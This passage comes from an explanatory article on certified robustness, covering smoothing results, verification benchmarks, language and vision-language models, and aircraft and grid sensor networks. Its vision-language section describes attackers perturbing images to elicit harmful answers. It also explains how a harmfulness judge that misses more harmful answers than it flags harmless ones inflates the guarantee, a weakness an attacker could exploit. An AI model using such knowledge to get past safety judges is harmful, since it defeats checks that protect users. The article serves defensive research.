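At this budget, models fine-tuned on noisy examples reached certified accuracy of 55% to 100% on two datasets, depending on the model, dataset and noise level. Without that fine-tuning, three of the four combinations of model and dataset reached only 14% to 33%. On a third dataset, the standard recipe reached at most 24%, but training on more noisy examples raised this to 76% for one model and 69% for the other. Li used 200 votes per input instead of the usual 100,000 because each vote requires running a large language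 model. Using fewer votes keeps the certified radii small but does not make them less valid.

The threat model still has the weakness that Gilmer and colleagues criticized. The certificate shows that small changes won't help an attacker, but a determined attacker would also try large ones. An attacker who controls a packet's size can change it by more than 5% of the range. Some features are flags that are either 0 or 1, and switching one is a change of size 1, far outside the guarantee.

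The problem is worse for malware, because its author can rewrite the whole program as long as it still works. The 2026 verification competition included a malware benchmark with 150 problems for three image-like classifiers with 4,000 inputs each. However, a proof for a small box of input values does not cover a rewritten program. Cullen and colleagues suggest edit distance as a better measure for sequences. It counts the elements an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces, which are at least the kinds of changes a programmer makes.

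### Text sent to language models

No certificate yet covers a complete large language model the way certified accuracy covers an image classifier. Jiang and colleagues applied their training method to BERT, a 2018 language model that is very small by current standards, and described full certification as infeasible. They instead measured accuracy under two word-replacement attacks, which does not provide a guarantee. Their best model classified 28.4% of film reviews correctly under one attack and 17.6% under the other.

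One way to handle the size of these models is to certify only a small part of the system. The competition benchmark safeNLP starts with questions to a chatbot, such as whether it is a robot or what medicine to take. A language model turns each question into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons sorts the lists into two classes. The benchmark's designers generated many rewordings of each question and drew the smallest box around the resulting lists. The verifier must prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same class.

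The proof is exact for the points in the box, but a new rewording can fall outside it, and the box can contain points that match no sentence or a sentence with a different meaning. The large model's conversion of words to numbers also remains unverified.

Smoothing can handle much larger models if the attacker can change only an image. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that answer a written question about a picture, where an attacker might alter the picture so that the model answers a harmful request. The model answers many times, each time with different random noise added to the picture, and a second language model classifies each answer as harmful or not. These classifications are the votes, so the usual formula gives a radius within which the majority verdict can't change. The same method applies to a robot that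 chooses from a fixed list of actions.

The guarantee depends on the judge. If the judge errs at a rate e, equally often in both directions, the true share of harmless answers p follows from the judged share q:

p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

If the judge's errors are symmetric and q is above one half, p is at least as large as q, so the user can ignore the errors and still get a valid radius. Without symmetry, the radius may not be valid. Suppose 90% of the answers are harmless and the judge misses one harmful answer in ten but never flags a harmless one. It then judges 91% of the answers harmless, which makes the radius too large. An attacker would benefit from a judge that misses harmful answers more often than it flags harmless ones. Attacks on chatbots more commonly change the words of the request, which Seferis and colleagues leave for future work.

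### Sensor errors in aircraft and power grids

A norm ball describes some hazards well, such as sensor error, and most of these hazards involve no attacker. If a network reads five sensors, each accurate to within 1% of its range, the true values lie within an l-infinity ball of radius 0.01 around the readings. A certificate at the readings then proves that the network would have reached the same decision from the true values. The engineer can take the radius from a data sheet. No adversary can choose a larger error, although a broken sensor could produce one.

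Such networks are also much easier to verify than image classifiers. ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, is the oldest example in the competition. Its 45 networks have five inputs and 300 neurons each. The ten properties to be proved specify which advice is acceptable across a range of positions and speeds. A proof therefore shows that the advice meets a requirement, not just that it is stable. This answers the main objection of Cullen and colleagues. When researchers first tried to verify these properties, some proofs took days and others never finished. The competition now allows just under two minutes for each.

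Collins Aerospace, an aircraft supplier, contributed a benchmark with networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. Each network takes 400 to 800 sensor values recorded during a flight as input. One set of properties requires the estimate to stay stable when 2 to 16 of these values are wrong by 5% to 40%. Another requires it to move in the right direction when the readings show more wear. The errors in the first set are much larger than the 0.8% that a radius of 2/255 allows on CIFAR-10, but they affect only a few inputs at a time.

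A benchmark for power grids shows that guarantees don't automatically match realistic conditions. Its networks predict how to run generators at the lowest cost, and the verifier has to prove that small changes in demand never lead to an overloaded line or a wrong voltage. The benchmark's designers concede that the changes they allow do not exactly match physical laws. The proof may therefore have to cover situations that can't occur, which makes it harder than necessary but still valid.

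Documented use of robustness proofs in regulatory certification is at an early stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods for machine learning in April 2023. Collins Aerospace describes robustness checks as a crucial step towards showing regulators that a network has no unintended behaviour, and presents its benchmark as a realistic case for future aircraft. Neither the report nor the benchmark amounts to an approved product whose safety depends on such a proof. Cullen and colleagues also judge that research projects on robustness certification remain far from practical use, and call for openly developed, carefully checked software like the tools for differential privacy.

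These fields have mainly adopted the verifiers from image classification. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track of the 2026 competition, which included collision avoidance, aircraft maintenance and control systems. Certified training matters less in these fields, because a network with five inputs can often be verified after ordinary training.
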